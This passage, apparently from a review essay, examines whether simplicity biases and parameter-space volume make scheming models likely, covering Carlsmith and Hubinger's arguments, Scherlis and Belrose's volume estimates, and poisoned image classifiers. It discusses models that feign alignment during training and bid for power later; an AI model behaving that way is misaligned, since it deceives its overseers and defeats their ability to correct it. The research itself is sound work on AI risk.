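In such a posterior, tiny differences in fit matter just as much. Fifty bits are about 35 nats, so over a million training examples, an average loss 0.000035 nats higher would cancel the advantage. A schemer's loss might well be that much higher, since it has to do extra reasoning about its training and about when to act. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning counts against schemers substantially more than a simpler goal counts in their favor. Hubinger agrees that the extra reasoning counts against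 schemers, but expects this to do little to prevent them, because the smallest models that fit their data in a double-descent experiment had the worst test results. That evidence is indirect, since a model's size is only a rough guide to how much reasoning it does.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a bias towards simple solutions could produce a misaligned model even if perfectly aligned behaviour were the only optimum on the training data. The free-energy formula allows this when data are limited, because simplicity can then outweigh fit.

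Carlsmith also points out that, under a strong simplicity bias, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce models with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this odd prediction, partly because it ignores the path training takes.

### Measuring the volumes

A sound argument of this kind would need:

- a measure over parameter settings, chosen independently of the conclusion;
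- evidence that training reaches each kind of solution in proportion to that measure;
- an estimate of how much of the measure belongs to schemers and how much to other models that do equally well in training.

A counting argument can use the distribution of the starting weights as its measure, but it is less clear whether training follows that measure. SGD and random sampling gave similar results on some image tasks, but on a hidden parity problem, SGD fails to find the solution that dominates the posterior. When Pakman and colleagues trained their base network on all 600 handwritten digits at every step, instead of on small batches, its accuracy on new digits was about seven points higher. A forecast based only on weight-space volume would be the same for both methods.

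Belrose has since worked on estimating volumes. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and move its weights in random directions until its predictions change by more than a set amount. They use the distances to estimate the probability that random starting weights would land in the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this probability was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. An image classifier poisoned by Huang and colleagues' method had a smaller region than a normal one, even on training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

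Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but the estimates are far too rough to settle this dispute. An advantage of 50 bits is about 15 orders of magnitude, while the simplest version of their method typically gives estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and they do not know how accurate their improved version is. Each estimate also covers only one region around one network, whereas the probability of scheming depends on the total over all such regions. They think real training probably does not sample from the exact posterior, and favour the weaker hypothesis that volume determines only which broad region of low loss training ends in.

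A large volume does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compared image classifiers trained on a small data set with others trained on more data from the same source. Both kinds fitted the small set, and the networks trained on more data generalised far better, but they occupied much smaller regions of parameter space when measured by loss on the small set. Poisoned networks also occupied smaller regions than normal ones, so a network in a small region may be unusually good or unusually bad. The small-data case may be the relevant one for scheming, since training is likely to include few situations in which a bid for power would really succeed.

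*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could compute fill a disproportionately large share of parameter space. Hubinger's count depends on a similar result for short programs in general. The paper describes whether that result holds, and how practical training methods interact with such a bias, as open questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly rates its main route to deceptive alignment, a close relative of scheming, anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it.
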